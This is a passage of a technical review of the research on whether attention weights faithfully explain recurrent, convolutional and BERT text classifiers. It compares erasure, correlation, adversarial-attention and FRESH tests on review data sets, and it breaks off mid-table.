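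For ordinary classifiers, the simplest way to answer the objection is to remove the same number of words at random. If removing a random fifth of the words lowers the film review's probability from 0.95 to 0.88, missing words in general cannot easily explain a fall to 0.60. This control is imperfect because a random fifth contains some evidence, so the fall of 0.07 isn't due only to the strangeness of the text. A random fifth also consists largely of words such as "the" and "of", and removing every verb, as a ranking might require, may leave a much stranger text. But two rankings tested on the same model, with the same replacement and number of words removed, share much of this distortion, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score alone.

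## Results for recurrent and convolutional classifiers

Three papers from 2019 started the argument over whether attention weights explain a classifier's predictions. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, claimed that they mostly do not. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed part of the evidence. Serrano and Smith independently studied the question using erasure. Bastings and Filippova note that all three papers implicitly define an explanation narrowly, as something that points to the inputs that mattered most to a prediction. All three tested small networks, mostly with recurrent encoders, so the results are evidence about the classifiers of that time.

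### Removing one attention weight

Serrano and Smith trained 24 networks, one for each combination of two layouts (hierarchical and flat), three kinds of encoder (recurrent, convolutional and none) and four data sets. Three of the data sets contain reviews with ratings, from IMDB (ten classes), Amazon and Yelp (five stars each). The fourth contains questions from Yahoo Answers, which the networks sort into ten topics.

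In their first test, Serrano and Smith erased the item with the highest attention weight in each text, renormalised the remaining weights, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then repeated this with a different item chosen at random from the same text. The table gives their results for the hierarchical recurrent networks, in which each item is a sentence, as percentages of test texts.

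| Data set | Both removals change the label | Only the top item does | Only the random item does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the label of 14.4% of IMDB reviews, while removing a random sentence changed 3.6%, so the attention weights contain some information about importance. The difference was smaller on Amazon reviews, at 10.3% against 5.4%. In about a quarter of the Amazon reviews where only one of the two removals changed the label, it was the random one.

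In most reviews, neither removal changed the label, so the test is uninformative for those reviews. Repetition in the text partly explains this, but Serrano and Smith still found it surprising because these networks typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

Removing an item can change the class probabilities without changing the predicted label, so they also measured the change in probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. Removing the top item usually changed the probabilities more than removing the random one. In the exceptions, the two items tended to have almost equal weights. But even when the top weight was larger by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect. So the item with the larger weight is usually more important, but a much larger weight doesn't imply that it is much more important.

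### Removing weights until the label changes

The second test removes items from the top of a ranking until the label changes, and compares four rankings: random order, attention weight, attention gradient, and attention times gradient. Removing items by attention weight often changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but the two rankings that use the gradient often needed far fewer removals than attention weight did. Attention times gradient usually needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone.

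Sixteen of the 24 networks had an encoder. In ten of these, the gradient ranking changed the label with fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. These counts include four networks that classify Yahoo topics rather than reviews.

Removing only the gradient's top-ranked item changed the label less often than removing only attention's in 14 of the 24 networks. Removing the product's top-ranked item changed the label more often than removing attention's in all 24. Serrano and Smith infer that the gradient's overall advantage comes from texts that need several removals to change the label under either ranking.

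The three-sentence film review from the discussion of attention times gradient shows how this can happen. Its sentences had attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and votes of 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0. Suppose these votes are for the difference between the positive and negative logits, and the bias is −0.3. The difference starts at 0.26, so the classifier labels the review positive.

| Removed so far | Attention order (1, 2, 3) | Gradient order (3, 2, 1) |
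|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| One sentence | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Two sentences | 1.70 | −0.20 |
| All three | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Removing the first two sentences in the gradient order changes the label. Removing sentences in the attention order changes the label only when no text is left. The first removal in that order makes the network more confident, because it takes out the sentence with the weakest vote.

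In any two-class network with a linear final layer, removing items in gradient order cannot raise the logit difference, because each removed item favors the predicted class at least as strongly as every item that remains. Attention weights have no sign, so ranking by them can remove opposing evidence early and strengthen the prediction. Serrano and Smith's networks have five or ten classes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, but the same mechanism probably explains much of the result. The gradient ranking can still start with an item that strongly favors the predicted class but has almost no attention weight, so removing it has little effect. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight reduces that risk.

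These experiments don't test word saliency. The gradient that outperformed attention in ten of 16 networks was taken with respect to the attention weights, and the experiments removed representations or whole sentences. Serrano and Smith's result therefore doesn't show that gradient heat-maps of words are more faithful than attention.

Even the better rankings often failed to give a short explanation. In the flat recurrent networks, many reviews kept their predicted label until a large share of the words was removed, and in some cases the median share was close to 100%. Removing the few words with high weights did not change the prediction in these reviews, so those words were not the reason for it. Even a perfect ranking would be hard to use as an explanation if hundreds of words were necessary.

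### What the encoder does to the result

Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoders were spreading evidence from a few informative words over many positions. They checked this against convolutional encoders, in which a word such as "superb" can affect only a few nearby representations. Labels changed after far fewer removals in the flat convolutional networks than in the flat recurrent ones. The difference was much smaller between the hierarchical networks, probably because a review has few sentences, so the neighbours of one sentence make up a large part of the review.

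In networks without an encoder, removing an even smaller share of words was enough to change the label. In the flat Amazon version of these networks, between 0.5% and 12.4% of reviews kept their label after losing half of their words, depending on the ranking. Random removal also changed labels sooner in most of these networks than in those with an encoder, so part of the drop reflects more fragile predictions rather than better rankings.

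In the networks without an encoder, attention did as well as the gradient or better, although the product of the two was still often the most efficient ranking. How misleading attention weights are therefore depends on the classifier. If each weight multiplies the embedding of a single word, that embedding contains no information from the other words, so a high weight at "superb" does concern that word.

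Removing the encoder lowers accuracy. The flat Amazon networks classified 56.6% of reviews correctly with a recurrent encoder, 54.4% with a convolutional one and 50.2% with none. On Yelp the figures were 62.3%, 60.7% and 58.2%. A developer who wants attention weights to be easier to interpret could accept the lower accuracy, but explanations of the simpler network would not account for the more accurate network's predictions.

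Serrano and Smith say that lower attention layers and the multi-headed attention of transformers could behave differently. They also defined importance by the predicted class alone, so a sentence that strongly supports 5 stars counts for little in a review the network rates 4.

### Comparing attention with word scores

Jain and Wallace applied a higher standard by asking whether attention identifies the important words in the input. They argued that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of word importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both properties on ten data sets covering text classification, question answering and logical inference. Their main network had a bidirectional LSTM encoder followed by one attention layer. On two-class IMDB, where the reviews averaged 179 tokens, it reached an F1 score of 0.88.

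For the first property, Jain and Wallace compared attention with leave-one-out and with a gradient score, which Neely and colleagues identify as input times gradient. They took the score's absolute value and held the attention weights constant during the backward pass. They therefore measured word saliency, unlike Serrano and Smith.

On IMDB, attention had an average Kendall correlation of 0.37 with the gradient score and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. A correlation of 0.37 means the two rankings order just over two thirds of word pairs the same way, while unrelated rankings would agree on half. The results for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank were similar. The lowest correlations with the gradient score, 0.08 and 0.13, came from messages about baseball and hockey.

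Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. In this network, attention and gradients had a correlation of about 0.65 on IMDB. They concluded that the recurrent encoder probably caused the recurrent model's low correlation, because it mixes information from different words before the attention layer.

This explanation agrees with Serrano and Smith's results, but the 0.65 is partly due to how the gradient score is calculated. In the simpler network, a word can affect the output only through its own position, so its gradient score contains its attention weight as a factor, as in Lopardo and colleagues' network. In the recurrent network, the gradient score of "superb" includes its influence at every position, so the attention weight at its own position is only one of many things that affect the score.

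Jain and Wallace acknowledge that most words in a long review are unimportant, and that the arbitrary order of these words could lower any correlation computed over the full ranking. But they argue that this noise should equally lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than either score's correlation with attention. They also acknowledge that the methods might agree on the few most important words, which a correlation over the full ranking would hide.

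Neely and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same kind of recurrent network, comparing attention with five other explanation methods. On IMDB, attention's correlations with those methods were 0.20 to 0.25, while their correlations with each other were 0.56 to 0.94. Attention was the exception in these networks, unlike in DistilBERT, although several of the other methods are closely related.

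### Changing the weights without changing the prediction

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's representations and changed only the attention weights. In one test they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, "waste" had a high weight and the network's output was 0.01, where 0 means negative. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006. In many other texts with a few large weights, moving those weights to arbitrary words also had little effect on the output.

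In the other test, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69. The search often came close to this maximum, which means that the two sets of weights highlighted almost entirely different words. For the negative review, the search moved attention from "waste" to words such as "was", and the output was still 0.01. They argue that a heat-map is misleading if another one that highlights different words fits the same prediction.

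The formula for a linear final layer suggests why such weights are easy to find. In a two-class network, the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the votes. A review of 179 tokens has 179 weights, and an alternative set only has to add up to 1 and keep the average almost the same. These two conditions leave 177 independent ways for the weights to vary. If a recurrent encoder has also made the votes similar, almost any set of weights gives nearly the same average.

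Alternative attention weights that give the same output are harder to find when a prediction depends on a few specific words. In one data set, the network labels hospital discharge notes for diabetes. Changing the attention weights often changed the output considerably when the network predicted diabetes, but the weights could vary freely when it predicted no diabetes, because there was no particular evidence to move attention away from. Film reviews are more like the notes predicted not to show diabetes, because they usually contain many opinion words.

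These tests show that the predictions often did not depend on the particular attention weights, so it would be wrong to say that the network classified the review as negative because it gave "waste" a high weight. But "waste" itself may still have been important. A recurrent encoder may have copied information from "waste" into the representation at "was", in which case both heat-maps could reflect information from the same word. Jain and Wallace also concede that the attention layer might never produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

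### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and objected only to the experiments with altered weights. They argued that the network computes attention weights with a layer trained together with the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace bypassed that layer and chose new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a single trained network could produce such weights across a whole data set. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several, so the existence of an alternative does not make the original false.

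Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every position the same weight. On IMDB, the F1 score on the positive class fell from 0.902 to 0.879, so attention helped somewhat, but most of the performance didn't depend on it. On the two news data sets, the score fell by less than 0.01. They remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped those two data sets from further tests.

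They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary when no one tries to manipulate them. The weights were stable on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank but varied a lot for one class of the diabetes task, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

They then trained a complete network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. For each text its training loss was

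L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how much the adversarial network's prediction ŷ_a differs from the original prediction ŷ_b. The second term, scaled by λ, rewards attention weights α_a that differ from the original weights α_b. Because the adversarial network has to compute its own weights, they can't be set arbitrarily for each review.

This worked fairly well on IMDB. One adversarial network had an F1 score of 0.906, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 between its attention and the original's. A slightly larger λ raised the divergence to 0.615, close to the maximum, and the F1 score was still 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that searching separately for each text considerably exaggerated how easily attention can vary, because in their own networks the same divergence came with larger changes in the predictions. But they confirm that a network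 can have very different attention weights from the original and predict equally accurately, which was much of Jain and Wallace's point.

In their last test, they replaced the recurrent encoder with a layer that processes each word without its context, and guided this simpler network with attention weights fixed in advance. If the weights identify useful words, the network should do well. The table gives the F1 scores on IMDB.

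| Source of the attention weights | Recurrent network | Network without context |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.879 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.902 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.902 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent network (λ = 0.001) | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simpler network was as accurate as the recurrent one when it used the original weights, but it was much less accurate with the adversarial weights than with equal weights. The original attention layer had evidently learned to select words that help predict the label. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary.

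The adversarial recurrent network in the last row predicted the label very accurately, although its weights were nearly useless to a network that had only individual words. This was possible because its encoder combines words before the attention layer. The guide test therefore measures whether the highlighted words predict the label, not whether the recurrent network relied on them. The original weights also come from a network with access to the whole review. If a review contains both praise and criticism, those weights may favour the words that match that network's prediction, and so reveal the prediction to the network that has only individual words.

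Comparing the original and adversarial networks also has a limit, because their learned parameters differ. They may reach the same label in different ways, and each may have attention weights that are faithful to it. Jain and Wallace avoided this problem by altering weights inside one network, but they used weights that the network might never produce. Serrano and Smith also erased weights inside one network. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection applies to this method too, because the attention layer never gives an item a weight of exactly zero, but erasing items in a random order makes the same kind of change and so provides a control.

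Wiegreffe and Pinter think the results do not undermine earlier work that used attention to give plausible explanations, but should worry anyone who wants a single faithful one. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still judged the debate unlikely to be resolved soon. The debate is hard to settle partly because the tests measure different things. For recurrent review classifiers, however, the results are reasonably consistent. Attention tends to favour words that predict the label, but the encoder mixes information from different words so thoroughly that the weights are a poor guide to what the prediction depended on.

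### Changing the attention layer

If mixing is the problem, a developer could change the network so that its attention weights apply more directly to individual words. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried this in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). They gave each word in the vocabulary an additional score s_i that depends only on the word and not on its context. The output of the attention layer becomes

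c = Σ_i α_i s_i h_i

They call the method task-scaling. Its simplest version learns one number for each word in the vocabulary and multiplies it by the sum of the numbers in the word's embedding. Because they kept the embeddings fixed during training, the resulting score works much like a word's weight in a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. Two more complex versions use the individual embedding dimensions, but the simplest gave the best IMDB results for the product.

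The new score affects the three attention-based rankings differently. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the logit is Σ_i α_i s_i (w · h_i) + b, so the attention gradient becomes s_i (w · h_i). The word's own score s_i is therefore a factor in the gradient and in the gradient's product with α_i, but it could affect the attention weight α_i only through training.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested five encoders: two recurrent, one convolutional, one that processes words separately, and BERT with an extra attention layer on top. They combined each with two forms of attention. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they removed words from the text and ran the entire network again. Their IMDB reviews each had fewer than 400 words and averaged 185.

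Removing the highest-ranked word rarely changed the predicted label of an IMDB review. In the original networks, it changed the label in 6.6% of reviews when words were ranked by attention, 7.1% by the attention gradient and 10.3% by their product. With the simplest version of task-scaling, the rate fell to 5.0% for attention but rose to 7.6% for the gradient and 12.0% for the product.

The next table shows the average fraction of words that had to be removed before the label changed. Lower values are better. The paper reports the first three rows as averages over all encoders and both forms of attention. The last three rows are averages of the ten separate values it gives for each method. Word omission is another name for leave-one-out.

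| Ranking on IMDB | Original networks | With task-scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Attention gradient | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Word omission | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Input times gradient | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.08 |

For the original networks, ranking words by attention weight clearly worked worst. Changing the label of an average review required removing about 70 words when they were ranked by attention, and about 31 when they were ranked by attention times gradient. Serrano and Smith's ordering of the attention-based methods therefore also holds on IMDB when the test removes words instead of attention weights.

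The table also includes gradients with respect to the embeddings, which Serrano and Smith's study could not compare. In the original networks, integrated gradients did slightly better than attention times gradient, and input times gradient did worse. But the average for input times gradient is considerably higher because of the networks with BERT, where it needed about 70% of the words. Without those networks, its average is about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for integrated gradients and 0.21 for word omission. The paper doesn't give separate IMDB figures for attention or attention times gradient in the original recurrent and convolutional networks, so they can't be compared directly with these values.

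Task-scaling reduced the fraction for the product from 0.17 to 0.07, or from about 31 words to 13. In networks other than BERT, task-scaling changed the F1 score by no more than 0.02. Chrysostomou and Aletras interpret the smaller fraction to mean that attention-based explanations became more faithful. They also report that, across all their data sets, the product in networks with task-scaling beat word omission, input times gradient and integrated gradients in networks without it in 40 of 50 comparisons.

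These comparisons are between explanations of different networks. The changed networks' predictions were easier to flip under every ranking in the table, including the three that don't use attention. Input times gradient improved by about the same factor as the product. Task-scaling may therefore have made the predictions depend on fewer words, which would make any reasonable ranking look better. The tables contain no random ranking, which would have shown how much easier the changed networks' predictions were to flip in general.

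Comparing rankings of the same changed network is fairer. For the recurrent networks with additive attention, attention times gradient needed 4% of the words in an IMDB review and integrated gradients needed 5%, a difference of about two words in an average review.

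## Results for BERT on Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova argued that anyone who wants to know which words mattered to a prediction should use input saliency methods instead of attention weights. These methods, such as input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion, score the input itself. Bastings and Filippova observed that most papers on attention had this same aim and were implicitly written for model developers, who need faithful explanations more than plausible ones. They thought it impossible to make a case for attention for that aim and that user.

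Their main reason was that saliency methods typically cover the whole computation, while attention weights come from one point in it. They did not think attention was much more convenient, because computing the gradients takes one line of code. They also found it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradient scores, since anyone who trusts those scores as the standard could use them as the explanation.

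Bastings and Filippova endorsed no particular saliency method and accepted that attention may suit other users and goals. A saliency method can cover the whole computation and still give a wrong explanation. Input times gradient, for example, covers every layer of BERT, but layer normalisation can nearly cancel its scores. Most of the classifiers in the 2019 debate were recurrent, so it was unclear whether Bastings and Filippova's advice would hold for BERT.

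### One attention score per word

BERT puts a special classification token at the start of every text and computes the label from that token's final vector. Anything that affects the label must therefore reach this token through attention, so *Learning to Explain* (2026) calls it a natural point to analyse. The paper trains a small network to turn BERT's attention patterns into scores that match the words people marked as important, so it aims for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

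Choosing the classification token still leaves 12 layers with 12 heads each. Chrysostomou and Aletras describe their attention score only as normalised attention and cite *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which Jain and Wallace wrote together with their former opponents Wiegreffe and Pinter. In that paper, a token's score is the weight that the classification token gives it in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads:

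α_i = (1/12) Σ_h α_i^(h)

The score leaves out the special tokens and sums the weights of each word's pieces. Other papers use other layers. For example, *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) also averages over heads but uses the last layer, on the grounds that representations become more abstract with depth. "Attention" in BERT can therefore refer to different quantities in different studies.

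Chrysostomou and Aletras compute attention times gradient by multiplying the attention weight α_i by the gradient of the output with respect to α_i. Their formula doesn't specify whether to multiply before or after averaging over the heads, which can change the score. Suppose one of two heads gives a token a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0, and the other gives it a weight of 0 with a gradient of 1. Multiplying first gives 0, but averaging first gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

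Ten earlier layers have mixed information from different words by the time the input reaches BERT's second-to-last layer. The results for recurrent networks suggest that this mixing should make the layer's attention weights a poor guide to individual words, which matters here because Chrysostomou and Aletras's test removes words rather than representations.

### Removing words from familiar reviews

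Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT-base separately on two-class IMDB and Yelp, the three Amazon categories and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They compared attention, attention times gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift with a random ranking. They did not include plain gradient saliency, which uses the length of the gradient, so these removal results don't show how faithful it is.

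The first table gives normalised comprehensiveness on test reviews from the same source as the training reviews. The second gives normalised sufficiency. Higher is better in both, and each score averages the results for 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

| Comprehensiveness | Random | α | x∇x | Integrated gradients | DeepLift | α∇α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
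| IMDB | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Pantry | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Amazon Musical Instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

| Sufficiency | Random | α | x∇x | Integrated gradients | DeepLift | α∇α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
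| SST | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Yelp | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Pantry | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Amazon Musical Instruments | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Attention times gradient has the highest score in every row. It beats the random ranking in comprehensiveness by between 0.08 (on Yelp) and 0.32 (on IMDB). Input times gradient beats random by only 0.02 to 0.07, and integrated gradients by 0.03 to 0.08. DeepLift does worse than random on two of the Amazon categories. The tables don't show how much these scores vary between training runs, so a lead of 0.02 may be due to chance.

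These results give little support to the advice to replace attention with saliency. Attention has higher comprehensiveness than input times gradient on IMDB and Pantry, and slightly lower on the other four data sets. Its sufficiency is better on four data sets, equal on Musical Instruments and worse on Digital Music. But Bastings and Filippova were right that an attention weight leaves out something important, because multiplying it by its gradient improves it considerably.

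When removing tokens raises the predicted class's probability, Chrysostomou and Aletras count the change as zero. A ranking would therefore get a positive comprehensiveness score even if its removals raised the probability as often as they lowered it. This raises the random baseline and may hide differences between weak methods.

The averages also seem lower than the mean of the scores at the four removal rates. On IMDB, the comprehensiveness of attention times gradient was 0.27, 0.55 and 0.73 at the first three rates. If the reported average of 0.48 were the mean of four scores, the fourth, with half the tokens removed, would be 0.37, which is an implausible drop. If the sum was divided by five instead, the fourth score would be 0.85. The averages therefore probably include a zero for removing nothing, which limits the highest possible score to 0.8 but doesn't affect comparisons between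 methods.

The results at individual removal rates also show that attention is worst at identifying the most important tokens. On Musical Instruments, where 2% of an average review is about one token, removing the top 2% gave a comprehensiveness of 0.05 for attention, 0.16 for random tokens and 0.40 for attention times gradient. On SST, attention scored 0.00 and random tokens 0.11. This pattern would occur if attention often peaked on punctuation.

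On IMDB, attention did better than random even at 2% of tokens, or about five. Removing the top fifth of a review's tokens gave 0.73 for attention times gradient, 0.47 for attention, 0.27 for input times gradient and 0.16 for random selection.

On Yelp, the differences between methods are consistently small, and attention times gradient is not always best. When Chrysostomou and Aletras kept only the top 10% of tokens, DeepLift had a sufficiency of 0.26, attention 0.23 and attention times gradient 0.22. The next experiment makes it unlikely that the differences are small because Yelp reviews repeat their opinions so often that no small set of words matters much.

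### Reviews from an unfamiliar source

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested each classifier, without retraining it, on two data sets it had not seen. Both came from the same group as its training set, either the film and restaurant reviews or the Amazon categories, which gave 12 combinations. The faithfulness scores often rose on the unfamiliar text, although Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected them to fall. The table groups some of their comprehensiveness results by test set.

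| Test reviews | Training data | Random | x∇x | α∇α | Lead of α∇α over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| IMDB | SST | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Attention times gradient had a large lead over random on Yelp reviews when the classifier was trained on film reviews. Its small lead in the fourth row is therefore mainly due to the classifier trained on Yelp, not the reviews being classified. That classifier was trained on 476,000 reviews and may use so many overlapping cues that removing any of them has little effect. If so, even a perfect ranking would score low. The lead over random, like the scores themselves, is thus unsuitable for comparing explanations of different classifiers.

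Chrysostomou and Aletras call the higher scores on unfamiliar text misleading because the random baseline rises too. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the baseline's comprehensiveness was higher on unfamiliar text than on the kind of review the classifier was trained on. A random ranking can't have become more faithful, so something else must have raised its score, and that probably explains at least part of the rise for the other methods.

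The paper doesn't identify the cause, but the normalisation could contribute. Suppose an empty input gets a probability of 0.50 and removing random words lowers the prediction by 0.02. If the prediction started at 0.95, the normalised score is 0.02 / 0.45 = 0.04. If it started at 0.70, as it might for an unfamiliar review, the same fall gives 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10. Text length may also matter. The classifier trained on IMDB had a random score of 0.16 on film reviews but 0.27 on SST sentences. Those sentences average 17 tokens, so removing one word removes a larger share of the text.

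The gradient methods also look weak here compared with the random baseline. When the Yelp classifier labelled SST sentences, input times gradient and integrated gradients both had a sufficiency of 0.41, the same as random tokens. When the Musical Instruments classifier labelled grocery reviews, input times gradient only equalled the random baseline in comprehensiveness, while attention and DeepLift fell below it. Attention times gradient scored 0.51, almost twice the baseline.

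Attention times gradient had the best average in all 12 combinations on both measures, though sometimes by only 0.01. It was not the best at every removal rate. With the top 2% of tokens removed from SST sentences, its comprehensiveness for the Yelp classifier was 0.09, compared with 0.12 for input times gradient and 0.08 for random.

A few examples suggest how training data affects which words these classifiers use. For the review "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend.", attention times gradient highlighted "delicious" in the classifier trained on grocery reviews. In the two classifiers trained on music products, it highlighted more general words such as "good" and "would recommend". This difference is plausible because reviewers rarely describe music products as delicious, but the examples only illustrate the highlights and don't test whether they are faithful.

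### Training a second classifier on the selected words

Chrysostomou and Aletras's other test uses FRESH, a procedure that follows *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. The fine-tuned BERT scores the words of each review, and FRESH keeps only the highest-scoring words, up to a fixed share of the review. A second BERT then learns to predict the label from those words alone. The table gives the second BERT's F1 scores in per cent.

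| Data set | Share kept | Full text | α | x∇x | Integrated gradients | DeepLift | α∇α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 90.1 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 87.7 |
| IMDB | 2% | 91.1 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Yelp | 10% | 96.9 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 20% | 70.6 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Amazon Pantry | 20% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.7 | 67.2 | 67.3 |
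| Amazon Musical Instruments | 20% | 71.5 | 62.1 | 45.6 | 48.6 | 69.7 | 69.8 |

Attention beats input times gradient on every data set, by 20 points or more on IMDB and close to 20 on Yelp. Chrysostomou and Aletras say their results largely agree with those of *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, which compared attention with input gradients and cited the papers that introduced plain gradient saliency. This is only indirect evidence about plain gradients. The table also has no row for randomly selected words, so it doesn't show how much of the 59.8 on IMDB five random tokens would have achieved.

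Some of the figures for integrated gradients look wrong. Its score of 65.8 on Digital Music and the standard deviation are identical to DeepLift's. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried keeping one unbroken run of words, and reported that this raised integrated gradients from 59.7 to 82.5 on IMDB. But in all 18 rows of the table for that test, the integrated gradients score and standard deviation exactly match another method's. This is probably a copying error, so the improvement is not reliable. Input times gradient, which has its own figures in that table, improved from 70.5 to 81.8 on Yelp.

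Chrysostomou and Aletras call models of this kind inherently faithful because the second classifier cannot use words it never receives. This is true of the second classifier, but the selection doesn't show how it used the words it received. As evidence about the first classifier, the test has the same weaknesses as Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide test. The selected words can predict the label even if the first classifier relied on others, and the selection itself may reveal the first classifier's prediction.

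Chrysostomou and Aletras found no consistent rank correlation between methods' removal scores and how accurate the second classifier is with the words they select, which suggests that the two tests measure different things. On Yelp, the correlation with FRESH performance was 0.82 for sufficiency and 0.55 for comprehensiveness, but on Pantry both were 0.16. For the Yelp classifier on SST sentences, both were −0.67. In that setting, attention times gradient had the best average removal scores but the worst FRESH result, 59.3 compared with 69.8 for attention.

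Only four of the 36 correlations were statistically significant. But each correlation covers just five scoring methods, and with five points it must be at least about 0.88 to be significant. The test could have missed fairly strong relationships.

The two tests disagree most clearly on DeepLift. On Digital Music and Pantry, it did worse than random in the removal test but almost as well as attention times gradient in FRESH. Part of the disagreement may arise because the tests weight the reviews differently. In Digital Music, the negative and neutral reviews contribute 6% of an average removal score but two thirds of an F1 score averaged over three classes. A method that works well on those reviews and badly on positive ones could therefore do well in FRESH and badly in the removal test.

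Chrysostomou and Aletras also checked whether two classifiers trained on different data highlight the same words. On IMDB reviews, they compared the top 10% of tokens for the IMDB classifier with those for the Yelp classifier. The two sets shared 59% of their tokens with input times gradient, 21% with attention times gradient, and 10% with random rankings. They were surprised that the methods with the lowest agreement did best in FRESH, and concluded that low agreement indicates less attachment to spurious patterns in the training data.

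It seems at least as likely that input times gradient mostly reflects features the classifiers shared before they learned to classify reviews, since they all started from the same pretrained BERT. This would fit the method's near-random removal scores. But agreement alone can't prove it, since two good classifiers should both use words such as "superb".

### The same data with different training

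Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, used the same six data sets and five scoring methods. This is not an independent replication. Their scores for ordinary BERT on SST and IMDB match Chrysostomou and Aletras's to two decimals, although they describe different removal rates, adding 5% and replacing 2% with 1%.

They propose changing the training procedure to penalise large gradients with respect to the embeddings, make predictions more stable under small changes to the embeddings, and train the attention weights to resemble integrated gradients. On IMDB, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention times gradient from 0.48 to 0.71 and that of DeepLift from 0.25 to 0.62. Input times gradient rose only from 0.23 to 0.31.

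The random baseline barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.17, so the higher scores aren't simply due to the classifier being more sensitive to missing words. On SST, DeepLift overtook attention times gradient in sufficiency, with 0.71 against 0.68. The large lead of attention times gradient over DeepLift therefore depends partly on how the classifier was trained, and, as with task-scaling, the better scores are for a different model.

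### Do the scores have the right sign?

A removal test can give a reasonable average score even if the top-ranked word often has the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues' 2022 test checks the sign of the item with the largest absolute score. They found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness barely reflected these sign errors. The table gives their average error rates and comprehensiveness scores.

| Method | Earlier attention models, wrong sign | Earlier attention models, comprehensiveness | Transformers, wrong sign | Transformers, comprehensiveness |
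|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 0.060 | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| α | 30.9% | 0.248 | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| x∇x | 12.1% | 0.310 | 50.1% | 0.090 |
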